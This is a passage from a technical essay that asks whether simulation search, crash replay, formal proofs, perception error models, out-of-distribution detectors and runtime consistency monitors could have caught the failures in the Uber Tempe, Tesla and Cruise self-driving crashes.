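Automated search makes testing less dependent on an engineer's imagination. The engineer defines a family of scenarios by a few adjustable quantities, such as a pedestrian's starting point, speed and angle. A program picks values, runs the simulation and scores how close the car came to a collision. It then picks new values near the most dangerous ones and repeats until the car crashes or the computing budget runs out.

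In the year of the Tempe crash, Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues demonstrated a related method on a simulated highway. To estimate the probability of a crash as well as find examples, their program sampled dangerous traffic behaviour more often than it really occurs and corrected for this in the estimate. It needed between a half and a twentieth of the effort of ordinary random sampling. Their simulator could run a complete driving system, including perception based on deep learning. But the scenarios included only highway traffic behaving in standard ways, so the search could not have produced a woman wheeling a bicycle across a city street, however long it ran.

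AV-Fuzzer, a search tool published in 2020, used a genetic algorithm to generate dangerous manoeuvres by keeping the worst cases found so far and recombining them. It found five distinct types of safety violation in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, while the methods its developers compared it with found at most two. The tool varied how other road users moved but not what they looked like. This kind of search is well suited to finding planning faults, but finds classification faults only by chance.

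For Tempe, the result would have depended on what the simulator passed to the driving software. Many simulators skip perception to save computing time and give the planner a perfect list of objects. With such a simulator, Uber's software would have received a steady "pedestrian" label and a correct speed, and could have predicted the crossing. The search would have found cases where a pedestrian stepped out late and the software suppressed braking, but it would have missed the changing classifications that started the sequence.

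There are two ways to include that failure. The simulator can generate artificial lidar and camera data and run the real perception software on them. This is demanding, because a classifier may respond differently to a simulated bicycle than to a real one. Or the search can treat perception errors as another adjustable quantity and feed wrong labels to the prediction software. With three wrong labels available ten times a second for five seconds, there are

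3⁵⁰ ≈ 7 × 10²³

possible sequences. No program could try them all, but it wouldn't need to. Each change of label erased the tracking history, so almost any sequence with frequent changes would have produced a run of useless forecasts. This second approach was cheap and needed no realistic images. It would have shown that the design could not tolerate an unstable label, though not how often a real pedestrian would cause one.

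A search could easily have found the failure with crossing trucks if its family of scenarios included crossing vehicles. The discovery would have been redundant, though, because the failure was already public.

### Replaying fatal crashes with another driver

Test scenarios can also come from real crashes. In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then replaced one participant at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations. In 52 of them, the software replaced the road user whose unexpected manoeuvre had started the conflict, and none of these simulations ended in a collision. A car that obeys red lights and speed limits avoids many such crashes by not causing them, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

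The other 39 simulations are more informative because the software had to respond to somebody else's mistake. The software prevented the collision in 82 per cent of them and made it less severe in another 10 per cent. The outcome hardly changed in the remaining 8 per cent, in all of which another vehicle had hit the car from behind. A follow-up study the next year compared Waymo's software with a model of a consistently attentive human driver in 16 reconstructed crashes. The software prevented 12 of them (75 per cent) and the model prevented 10 (62.5 per cent).

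These studies provide little evidence about perception. The team worked from police reports, which can be used to estimate each vehicle's position and speed but contain no lidar returns or camera images. A simulation therefore has to use made-up sensor data or bypass perception. An error like Uber's alternating labels would appear only if the made-up data happened to trigger it. Waymo's researchers also acknowledged that a single simulated run of each crash may not show how the software would perform if small details changed.

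The choice of crashes also limits what such a test can find. People die in ordinary traffic because drivers speed, run red lights or fail to look, so a collection of fatal human crashes contains many of those situations. It is much less likely to contain a pickup towed backwards at an angle, or a pedestrian thrown by one car into the path of another, a crash that Cruise could replay only after it had happened.

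## Would formal methods have found them?

A simulation search can test thousands of variations of a scenario and still miss the dangerous one. A formal proof covers every input in a defined set. This helps with a crash only if the set includes what happened on the road and the property being proved rules out what the system did. Researchers have developed formal checks for single images, the list of detected objects as it changes over time, the planner, and the whole loop from sensor to brakes.

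### Proofs about a single image

The usual guarantee for a neural network that labels images is local robustness. An engineer takes one image, x₀, and a small number, ε, and proves that the network f gives the same label to every image x that differs from x₀ by at most ε at each pixel:

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f(x) = f(x₀).

If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, the proof covers far more images than anyone could test, and a person could hardly tell them apart. It shows that faint sensor noise or tampering too slight to see cannot change the label.

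When a person pushes a bicycle at night, the frame and wheels cover part of her legs, and many pixels there may differ by 50 levels or more from an image of her with empty hands. Raising ε to 50 doesn't help. A dim night image may span only 100 levels of brightness, so changes of up to 50 levels can turn it, or an image of a vehicle in the same light, into the same uniform grey. The network cannot label that grey image both "pedestrian" and "vehicle", so no useful network is robust at ε = 50.

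The trailers in the two Florida crashes were just as far outside such a set. The camera chip in the Williston car relied on images of the backs of vehicles, and the side of a trailer differs from those images by far more than a small change in brightness.

The guarantee also concerns the network's own label, which may be wrong. A network that labels everything "other" is perfectly robust.

A failed robustness check might have been more useful in Tempe than a successful one. Elaine Herzberg's label alternated between "vehicle" and "other" several times in about a second as she walked steadily, which suggests that the sensor data lay close to the boundary between the two labels. A check on such data might have shown that a tiny change could flip the label. But Uber would have needed recordings of someone like her to run it. Its software also combined lidar, radar and camera data, and a limit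 on the change to each pixel is not a natural way to measure changes in that combination.

### A rule for tracking histories

Uber's software failed most seriously when it changed an object's label from one frame to the next and stopped using the object's earlier positions. Temporal logic is a notation for properties of this kind, which relate one moment to another. Adel Dokhanchi and colleagues (2018) developed a version for perception, Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL). Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, extended it to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which can also express where objects are and whether they overlap. They cite the Tempe crash as a reason for the work.

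One of their requirements is that an object keeps its class once it has one. In slightly simplified notation:

□ ∀a@x. □ ∀b. (b = a → C(b) = C(a))

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| □ | In this frame and every later one |
| ○ | In the next frame, if there is one |
| ∀a@x | For every object a in the frame, with the frame's time stored as x |
| ∀b, ∃b | For every object b in the frame; for at least one object b |
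| b = a | b has the same identifying number as a |
| C(a) | The label of a |
| H(a) | How many earlier positions of a the path prediction can use |
| σ(a) | The box that a occupies |
| ∧, → | And; if … then |

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested the requirement on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving video, after a neural network had labelled the objects. The network labelled one object in the first frame a cyclist, with 75 per cent confidence. In the second frame the confidence fell to 57 per cent, and in the third, 0.08 seconds after the first, the label changed to "pedestrian". These frames therefore violate the requirement. Detecting the error did not require the correct label, since an object whose class changes must have been mislabelled at some point.

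Label changes are so common that engineers may prefer a looser rule. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring the right class in four frames out of five. Skysong Innovations, which markets inventions from Arizona State University, gives the example of a rule that if a cyclist's label starts with a probability above 70 per cent, the probability must not fall below 60 per cent in the next five frames. The KITTI cyclist breaks that rule too, after one frame.

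A steady label would have helped in Tempe only if it was the right one. The software assumed that an object labelled "other" stood still, so a constant "other" would have satisfied the formula and left Herzberg without a predicted path across the road. The design fault was the link between label and history, and a different property addresses it directly:

□ ∀a@x. ○ ∀b. (b = a ∧ C(b) ≠ C(a) → H(b) ≥ H(a))

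If an object's label changes from one frame to the next, the driving software must still have at least as many of the object's earlier positions as it had before. The function H is not part of the published logic, but the researchers' software accepts user-defined functions.

Uber's design violates this property. The label "bicycle" lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and the data points in the NTSB's timeline appear to be a tenth of a second apart, so the software had about ten earlier positions by the end. When the label then changed to "other", the number of earlier positions fell to zero. The formula requires 0 ≥ 10, which is false. Any recorded drive in which the software relabeled an object with a history would have shown the same violation, even if the object wasn't a person and the car wasn't in danger.

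There is a loophole, however. The property applies only if the object keeps its identifying number. The NTSB describes relabelled objects as "nonpersisting", and Uber's software may have given Herzberg a new number each time. If it did, no object in the data ever changed its label, and the formula is true. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume unique, lasting numbers in most of their examples. As a substitute, they suggest matching boxes that overlap between frames, but they also require the two boxes to have the same class, and that would exclude exactly the objects that matter here. Dropping the class condition gives a stronger rule:

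□ ∀a@x. ○ ∃b. (σ(a) ∩ σ(b) ≠ ∅ ∧ H(b) ≥ H(a))

One rule is that, for every object, the next frame must contain an overlapping object with at least as much history. Herzberg moved about 17 centimetres in a tenth of a second, much less than the length of her bicycle, so her boxes in consecutive frames would have overlapped on a map of the road. The rule needs an exception for objects that leave the sensors' range.

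This version also covers objects that disappear. Cruise's software would have broken the rule when it lost track of the pedestrian in San Francisco. Tesla said its software did not "consistently" detect the truck at Delray Beach. If that means the truck appeared in the list and then dropped out, the rule would probably have flagged it too. At Williston there may have been nothing to flag, because a formula about every listed object is true when the list is empty. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume that the detector always detects objects.

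Finding the fault would not have been enough to repair Uber's software. Even with a full history, it would have treated an object labelled "other" as static. A repair requires another rule, for example that the software may not predict a static path for an object that has moved more than a metre in the last second. The software broke this rule too, 1.5 seconds before impact.

Engineers can check formulas like these on recorded drives before a crash happens. Checking can take impractically long in the most general form of the logic, but a computer can efficiently check formulas that, like these, store only one moment at a time. Running the same checks while the car drives raises further timing problems. Anand Balakrishnan, a computer scientist who led a study of such methods, compares them to crash tests, according to USC Viterbi. But a crash test has a pass mark, and the NTSB mentions no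 limit that Uber had set on label changes or lost histories.

### Proving that the planner brakes

Proofs about planning are more mature, because engineers know the equations that govern a car's motion. The best-known example comes from Mobileye, which supplied the camera chip in the Williston car. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules about distances and responses. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), RSS is more a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions than a way of driving, and the aim is to prove mathematically that complying with them prevents collisions.

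For one car behind another, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The rear car may still accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then it brakes at b or harder. The front car may brake at up to B. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond this way until the gap is safe again.

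An obstacle that stands still makes the last term zero. For a car at 20 metres per second (45 mph) that does not accelerate, takes one second to respond and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the safe gap is

20 × 1 + 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 49 metres.

With a response time of a tenth of a second, the safe gap is about 31 metres. RSS therefore permits a delay like Uber's one-second suppression of braking if the car keeps an extra 18 metres to allow for it, but it requires real braking when the delay ends. When Uber's planner calculated that it could not avoid the collision, it slowed the car only gently. An engineer who compared the planner with this rule would have found the difference without any crash data. The theorem gives no guarantee for a car that first detects an obstacle inside the safe gap, but requiring the car to brake makes just as much sense there.

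The other limits of RSS come from its assumptions. It assumes that the positions and speeds from perception are correct. For much of the approach, Uber's software treated Herzberg as standing still in the next lane, where a stationary person would not be in danger. RSS also relies on other road users to follow the rules. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) summarizes the claim as saying that there would be no accidents if all cars in traffic complied. In both Florida crashes, the truck driver failed to yield.

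A proof may also cover only part of a theory. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about continuous motion, to prove RSS free of collisions, and then turns the model into code for testing in simulation. The proof covers longitudinal motion, along the lane, but Herzberg and both trucks came from the side.

A proof depends even more on the specification than on the object list. If Uber had verified its planner against its own rules for emergencies, the planner would have passed, because it followed them exactly. The NTSB writes that the system withheld emergency braking "in accordance with its design".

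Even without an outside requirement, a model checker (a program that explores every state a design can reach) could have shown that, under those rules, the full-braking option after the delay can never apply to an obstacle that stays in the way. The braking needed to stop from speed v within distance d is v² / 2d, which keeps rising while the car waits. In Tempe, it rose from about 8.4 to about 45 metres per second squared during the delay, if Herzberg is treated as stationary in the car's path. Uber's engineers may not have noticed that the option was unreachable in such cases, but they intended the operator to do the emergency braking, so the finding might not have changed their minds.

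The software that decides what to do after a collision is easier to check with a model checker, because it deals with a few categories instead of continuous motion. A model checker could have tried every combination of object, place of impact and severity in Cruise's software and found that a side impact breaks the rule "never drive on after touching a possible pedestrian". The same software would have passed a check against Cruise's own rule, which allowed the car to pull over after some side impacts.

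*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey that examines the Uber, Tesla and Cruise cases, recommends runtime shielding among other measures. A shield is separate software that checks each planned action against a safety rule and overrides any action that breaks it. In Tempe, a shield that required immediate full braking could have made the impact less severe. But it would probably not have acted much before the planner recognised the emergency, because it would have used the same list of objects and predicted paths.

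### Proofs that include perception's mistakes

A proof about the whole car has to describe what the cameras and neural networks do, and no one can write exact equations for that. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and neural network with a table of measured errors. It studies an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The system's neural network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing.

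The researchers sorted the aircraft's heading into three states and counted how often the network reported each one in 11,108 images.

| True state | Images | Network reports 0 | Network reports 1 | Network reports 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They combined these percentages with a simple model of the aircraft and its controller. At each step, the model draws a reported state at random from the row for the true state, the controller acts on it, and the aircraft moves. A model checker then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees from it.

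The table contains a zero because the network never took state 1 for state 2 in 2,101 images, so the model treats that mistake as impossible. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.14 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. Păsăreanu and colleagues account for this uncertainty by calculating confidence intervals for the final probability from the number of images behind each entry. The intervals help with rare mistakes in conditions that the images include, but they do not cover a person pushing a bicycle if no image shows one. The analysis assumes that the images are a representative sample from conditions that do not change, and the researchers call relaxing this assumption important future work.

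Even a few images of the right kind can disappear in an average. Suppose that a developer records 1,000 pedestrians, five of whom are pushing bicycles, and that the software labels those five wrongly in every frame and everyone else correctly. The measured error rate is 0.5 per cent per frame. Lidar followed Herzberg for 5.2 seconds, or 52 frames at ten per second. A model that draws each frame's error separately puts the chance of 52 wrong labels in a row at

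0.005⁵² ≈ 10⁻¹²⁰,

although it really happens to one pedestrian in 200. The proof would be mathematically correct and would dismiss the crash as practically impossible.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem by building a separate error model for each environmental condition. With a separate model for people pushing bicycles, the five bad cases would have an error rate of 100 per cent and the proof would correctly fail, but only if someone had already listed that condition. An earlier method, in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), also starts from tables of classification errors but covers only static surroundings, so it could not have represented Herzberg walking across the road.

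*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) bounds the errors over whole runs, which allows for mistakes that persist from frame to frame. In the basic method, an engineer records 99 runs, notes the largest perception error in each and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The largest error in a new run has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no greater than the 95th value. The engineer then calculates every position the vehicle could reach if perception errs by up to that amount, and checks that none is unsafe. Geng and colleagues refine this by using different limits in different situations, since a camera image may blur at high speed, for example. They tested their method on a standard simulation of a car climbing a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car.

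The probability holds only if the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that it could have come anywhere in the sequence without changing the statistics. A run with a condition missing from the recordings is not exchangeable with them. Even with exchangeable runs, a 95 per cent guarantee would allow 2,500 of Uber's 50,000 drives on the Tempe route to exceed the limit. To reduce the rate to one drive in a million, this basic method needs at least 999,999 recorded runs.

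A limit on error also does not describe every failure. The method treats perception's output as the true value plus some error, which suits a position that is half a metre off. But a trailer missing from the list of detected objects has no estimated position, so the model would need a separate term for missed objects and measurements of how often objects are missed.

Engineers can also replace measured rates with a contract that states what the planner's proof assumes about perception. The proof might assume, for instance, that perception reports the speed of every moving object within 60 metres to within half a metre per second. In Tempe, writing such a contract would at least have made the gap obvious, because Uber's software had no speed for an object it had just relabelled. The perception team would still have to show that their software meets the contract, because the planner's proof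 only assumes that it does.

New data collected on the road can show whether an error model matches conditions there. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) combines a guarantee based on sample runs with a later check against data from the place of deployment. Uber could have made such a check with its recordings of people crossing midblock, which included many encounters that ended safely.

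### Does writing a specification reveal what is missing?

Some of the benefit of formal methods may come before any proof, when engineers have to write down exactly what the software must do. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must label every object. This could mean every object in the lidar's range or every object above a certain size in the image, and until someone decides which, any behaviour is acceptable. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a project summary, raises the question of how long a system should keep track of a hidden object. That question bears directly on the pedestrian whom Cruise's software lost and the police officer whom a Waymo car apparently lost sight of in 2026.

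The safety specialist Peter Ladkin made a similar case about Tempe shortly before the NTSB adopted its final report. In an exchange reproduced in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (Driscoll, 2019), he argued that decent hazard identification, a systematic search for ways a design could cause harm, would have exposed both the treatment of jaywalkers and the discarded trajectories. Because the software discarded trajectories, he wrote, it could have no rule that reacted to a moving object on a collision course "whatever we think it is". Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, questioned the need for detailed labels at all and suggested two classes: objects that pose a collision hazard and objects that a car can safely hit. Under that scheme, switching between "vehicle" and "bicycle" would not have erased Herzberg's trajectory. But the choice between the two classes can also go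 wrong, as it did when Waymo's software gave a wooden utility pole a low damage score.

Uber's design weakens the argument that writing things down is enough. Its provision for pedestrians away from crosswalks suggests that somebody had considered the case and accepted a solution that failed when the software mislabeled the pedestrian. Uber also deliberately chose not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable, and Tesla deliberately limited its automatic emergency braking (AEB) to rear-end collisions. A more precise specification would have stated these choices more clearly, and a proof would have confirmed that the software carried them out.

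Precision could have helped in Florida by making an assumption explicit. A proof that Autopilot was safe would have had to assume that nothing crosses the road, and an engineer can allow the system to switch on only where a stated assumption holds. But Tesla had already stated roughly that assumption in its manuals and did not enforce it.

The strongest argument for formal specification is that engineers can write some rules without foreseeing a particular scenario. The history rule follows from the fact that changing an object's label does not move the object, so a team that had never imagined a woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue could have written it. The same team could have written rules that moving objects are not static and that people do not vanish. These rules cover the tracking faults in the Tempe and Cruise crashes. They cannot determine whether a car should brake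 to make a crash less severe or respond to crossing trucks, because those are decisions about what the system is for.

Such rules also look more obvious after a crash. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote their requirement for stable labels with Tempe in mind, so their work shows that the logic can express the requirement, but not that Uber's engineers would have thought of it in 2017.

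## Would out-of-distribution detection have raised an alarm in time?

A rule about tracking histories helps only if an engineer thinks to write it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector compares each input with the training data and flags whatever looks different, so in principle it can react to an object that nobody foresaw. Other runtime monitors use the perception system's output instead of the training data, and look for contradictions such as an object classified first as a vehicle and then as a bicycle.

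### Scoring a pixel or an object

MaxLogit, one of the simplest OOD scores, uses numbers that a classifier already calculates. Before a neural network chooses a label, it gives every class a raw score called a logit, which is high when the input strongly resembles that class. Software normally converts the logits into percentages that add up to 100, but MaxLogit takes the largest logit directly. If that logit is low, the input is probably unlike the training data.

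The numbers in this table are invented.

| Object | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Bicyclist | Highest percentage | Largest logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 9.0 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 43% | 9.0 |
| Unfamiliar | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 43% | 2.1 |

The percentages are the same because they depend only on the differences between the logits. With a threshold of 4, MaxLogit flags only the second object. Engineers use recorded data to set the threshold, for instance so that 95 per cent of familiar objects pass.

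Some networks label every pixel of a camera image. Each pixel has its own logits, so the calculation gives a map of how strange each part of the scene looks. Other networks draw a box around each object, and the same calculation gives one score per box. *ALOOD* (2026) compares a newer method with several of these per-box scores, using lidar data from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes. It treats nine object classes as unknown and trains the detector only on scenes without them. In nuScenes' list, these classes include pushchairs, wheelchairs and things that people push or pull, such as bins, so the man with the rubbish bin would be a fair test.

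Other methods train the network on unfamiliar objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cuts objects out of a general photograph collection and pastes them into street scenes at random sizes and positions.

### Good scores on the benchmarks

Most recent studies of camera images report two numbers. The first, FPR95, is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is set just low enough to flag 95 per cent of the anomalous ones. The second, average precision, is roughly the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over all thresholds.

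*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports results on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark with one track for larger anomalies anywhere in the scene and another for small obstacles on the road. *OoDDINO* (2025) uses Fishyscapes, which has one set of images with artificially inserted objects and another with small objects on real roads. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) scores lidar points instead of pixels.

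| Method | Data | FPR95 | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation* | SegmentMeIfYouCan, larger anomalies | 2.89% | 92.83% |
| *OoDDINO* | Fishyscapes, inserted objects | 0.27% | 95.26% |
| *OoDDINO* | Fishyscapes, small objects on the road | 0.06% | 93.12% |
| *Neural Distribution Prior* | Lidar | 1.43% | 74.24% |

These are strong results, but even a small false-alarm rate matters when nearly everything in view is ordinary. In a lidar scan with 100,000 ordinary points and one strange object of 50 points, a method with an FPR95 of 1.43 per cent would flag about 48 of the object's points and 1,430 ordinary ones. Software can discard isolated points and keep clusters. A stricter threshold also removes many of the false flags, but it misses more of the object.

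A third common measure, AUROC, hides this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous point scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. In the lidar study, a simpler version of the method ranked points well, with an AUROC of 94.54 per cent, but nearly everything it flagged was ordinary, and its average precision was only 2.09 per cent.

In ALOOD, the same name stands for a different measure. Its FPR95 is the share of unknown objects that the method accepts as familiar when it accepts 95 per cent of the familiar ones. At that setting, the method wrongly flags the other 5 per cent, so a car with 30 familiar objects around it would have one or two flagged at any moment.

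The choice of objects in the benchmarks is a more serious limitation for judging the crashes. Many of these methods, including *SAFe* (2026), train on Cityscapes, a set of street images with 19 labelled classes, and the benchmarks count only things outside those classes as anomalies, such as animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. The 19 classes include person, bicycle, car, truck and pole, so most of what the cars hit would not count as an anomaly. A network that labels pixels might correctly label Elaine Herzberg as a person and her bicycle as a bicycle. An OOD score would then show no anomaly, even though Uber's classifier had trouble classifying the combination.

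### Uber's software had already labelled her unknown

Uber's software labelled unknown objects "other", so the label worked as a crude out-of-distribution alarm. The software gave Herzberg that label from lidar data 5.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away, and did so again several times. A better out-of-distribution detector could hardly have flagged her much earlier.

Uber's software labelled the pedestrian "other" early enough to serve as a warning, but it was designed to assume that an object with that label would stay still. Cruise's software, which treated an unknown object as a possible vulnerable road user, shows that a more cautious response was feasible. However, bushes, bins and signs may also be labelled "other", so a cautious car could slow for them unnecessarily. The NTSB did not publish how often Uber's software used the label, so there is no way to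 calculate how often this would have happened.

### An object without a box

Out-of-distribution detection that scores each bounding box cannot flag an object that was never given a box. At Williston, the trailer apparently never reached the object list, so this kind of detection would have had no box to score for it, however good the method was.

AUROC and FPR95, the standard measures, leave out unknown objects that the detector never boxes, because they are calculated only from the boxes it draws. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) tests a common detector, trained on a large collection of driving images called BDD100K, on other images containing unknown objects. In some, the detector draws boxes around the wrong things, and in others it draws none. The paper therefore adds measures from a related field, which count an unknown object as found only if the software labels it unknown and draws a box that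 overlaps the true box by more than half the area the two cover together.

According to *Detecting What Matters* (2025), most OOD methods assume that a classifier has already processed the object. The paper's method instead builds the decision into the detector, which sorts objects into harmful and harmless. These classes resemble the two that the Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll suggested after Tempe. On unfamiliar objects, the detector's score for the harmless class (mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1) fell to 0.344, largely because it often mistook background for harmless objects. It mistook background for harmful objects less often. Mistaking background for a harmless object is the less serious error for a car, since it gives the car no reason to brake.

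Out-of-distribution detection that scores every pixel can flag an object even when the detector has drawn no box around it. It could have flagged the trailers in the two Florida crashes if they differed enough from the network's training data. A network trained only on the backs of vehicles might well have given the side of a trailer a high out-of-distribution score. A network trained on Cityscapes would probably have labelled it a truck, which would have been better than an alarm.

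The car would also have needed the distance to the flagged patch, which might be a trailer across the lane, a bridge or a billboard. Lidar measures distance directly, but a single camera does not, and neither of the Florida cars used lidar.

### Checking for contradictions

In 2020, Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed model assertions, which are short functions that check a model's inputs and outputs and return a warning when they seem inconsistent. One of their assertions flags an object that vanishes from a video and reappears a moment later, and another flags an object that appears only briefly. A third flags several bounding boxes crowded onto one object. A fourth projects the boxes from a lidar detector onto the camera image and checks whether the camera's detector found something in the same places.

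The researchers examined 50 randomly chosen warnings from each assertion and found that between 88 and 100 per cent were for real errors. The model had made some of these errors with high confidence, so a monitor that relied on that confidence would have missed them. But the percentages don't measure how many errors the assertions missed. Many real errors are also harmless on the road, such as a parked car disappearing from the list for a tenth of a second.

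PerceMon, a tool that Anand Balakrishnan and colleagues published in 2021, does the same job with formulas in temporal logic, including the kind of history property that engineers could check on recordings. The researchers connected it to a driving simulator and monitored a running object detector and tracker. Two limitations matter more on the road than on a recording. If a formula refers to later frames, the monitor has to wait for them. The monitor also has to make 2,500 comparisons per frame for 50 objects when a formula compares every object with every other, or 125,000 when it compares them in threes.

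If a radar and a camera disagree, a monitor can detect that something is wrong, but either sensor could be at fault. Pasquale Antonante, Luca Carlone and colleagues studied when a monitor can also identify the faulty part. With three independent sources and one fault, the monitor can identify the faulty source because both comparisons that involve it fail and the third succeeds. To identify up to t faults in this way, a system needs at least 2t + 1 sources that it can compare with each other.

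In 2023 the group tested several versions of such a monitor on Baidu's Apollo software in a driving simulator, using realistic faults. The monitors outperformed simpler methods, added little computing time and could have prevented some of the simulated accidents. Because the researchers knew which faults they had inserted, the experiment is good evidence that the method can trace known kinds of fault, but weaker evidence that it can trace unforeseen ones.

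The Tempe crash does not fit this scheme well. Comparing the radar and lidar labels would have revealed a contradiction 5.2 seconds before impact, but both labels were wrong, so a monitor could not have identified the pedestrian correctly by choosing between them. The useful information was the radar's speed estimate, which a monitor could have kept without classifying her.

At Delray Beach, an assertion that checks for vanishing objects might have flagged the truck, but probably with very little time left, because the front of the truck entered the car's path only about 2.6 seconds before impact. A check that compares sensors needs at least one of them to report an object, and in the Philadelphia crash the Ford's log lists no vehicle ahead for the crucial second.

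### Replaying the Tempe log

The changing labels that Uber's software gave Herzberg are the clearest target for a consistency monitor. Suppose a monitor counts how often an object's label changes within two seconds and raises an alarm when the count reaches a set number. It has to identify the object by position, because the software may have treated each relabelled object as new. It starts counting at the first lidar label, so it leaves out the earlier switch from radar to lidar.

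The NTSB gives exact times for the label changes at 4.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, but not for each change between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds. The last two rows of the table therefore show the latest time the alarm could have come.

Under Uber's limits on braking, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. The last column includes the one-second delay that Uber's software imposed before braking in an emergency. The distances are estimates from the recorded speeds.

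| Changes needed for an alarm | Seconds before impact | Distance left | Braking at once | Braking after one second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.2 | 81 metres | Stops 39 metres short | Stops 19 metres short |
| 2 | 3.8 | 73 metres | Stops 31 metres short | Stops 11 metres short |
| 3 | 2.7 at the latest | 51 metres | Stops 9 metres short | Hits her at about 26 mph |
| 4 | 2.6 at the latest | 49 metres | Stops 7 metres short | Hits her at about 28 mph |

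If the alarm had led directly to braking, all four rules would have triggered it in time for the car to stop. Uber's planner detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so the slowest rule would have raised the alarm 1.4 seconds earlier. With the one-second wait, the alarms from the two slower rules might have come too late to prevent the collision, but any impact would have been at well below the actual 39 mph.

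The alarm could have gone to the operator instead. Full braking had to begin about 1.2 seconds before impact, so the two-change rule would have given her 2.6 seconds to look up, find a pedestrian in the dark and react. The three-change rule would have given her as little as 1.5 seconds. The consultants who analysed the Cruise crash allowed a driver 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. By that standard, she might have stopped in time under the two-change rule, but not after the latest possible alarm under the three-change rule.

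A third option would have been to pass the warning to the path prediction software. The software could then have ignored the goal it usually assumed for that label and predicted a path from the object's recent positions alone. That forecast would have given the planner a reason to slow down and, unlike an alarm alone, would have shown where Herzberg was going.

The replay's obvious weakness is that it is easy to find a rule that fits a log after reading it. The log contains one pedestrian, and it doesn't show how often the rule would have raised a false alarm for something like a swaying branch.

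### What a false alarm costs

Uber said it suppressed braking because it was concerned about false alarms, and that concern was reasonable. According to the NTSB, in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The board does not say whether sudden braking caused any of these crashes, but they show that a driver behind an automated car can't be relied on to stop.

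False alarms have to be rare. If a monitor had raised one an hour during Uber's nearly 20,000 hours on the route, and the cars had braked hard each time, they would have braked needlessly about 20,000 times for one fatal crash. The actual rate might have been higher. The cyclist's label changed so quickly in the KITTI frames that a monitor that reacted to every change would probably have been unusable.

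Waiting for more evidence before raising an alarm leaves the car less distance in which to stop. In the Tempe log, requiring three label changes instead of two could have delayed the alarm by 1.1 seconds. The car travelled about 22 metres in that time, roughly half its stopping distance. The delay might still be worthwhile if requiring the third change eliminated most false alarms, but engineers would need recordings of ordinary driving to find out.

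They can also limit the alarm to objects that could end up in the car's path, since an unstable label on a bush far from the road is harmless. The monitor could check whether the object, moving at walking pace in any direction, could reach the car's lane before the car has passed. Herzberg would have met that condition at the second label change, since someone walking at 1.7 metres per second covers more than six metres in 3.8 seconds. Anyone standing at a kerb would also meet it, so the filter reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them.

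Antonante and colleagues proposed a more precise filter in 2023. After a monitor finds a perception fault, their software constructs a plausible alternative scene and calculates how much riskier the car's planned path would be there. The software raises no alarm if the fault leaves the risk unchanged, however large the fault is. On recorded city driving, the method scored twice as high as the best competing method on a measure that combines missed dangers and false alarms. In Tempe, the alternative scene would have needed to contain a person crossing the road, so the method would again have depended on someone including that possibility.

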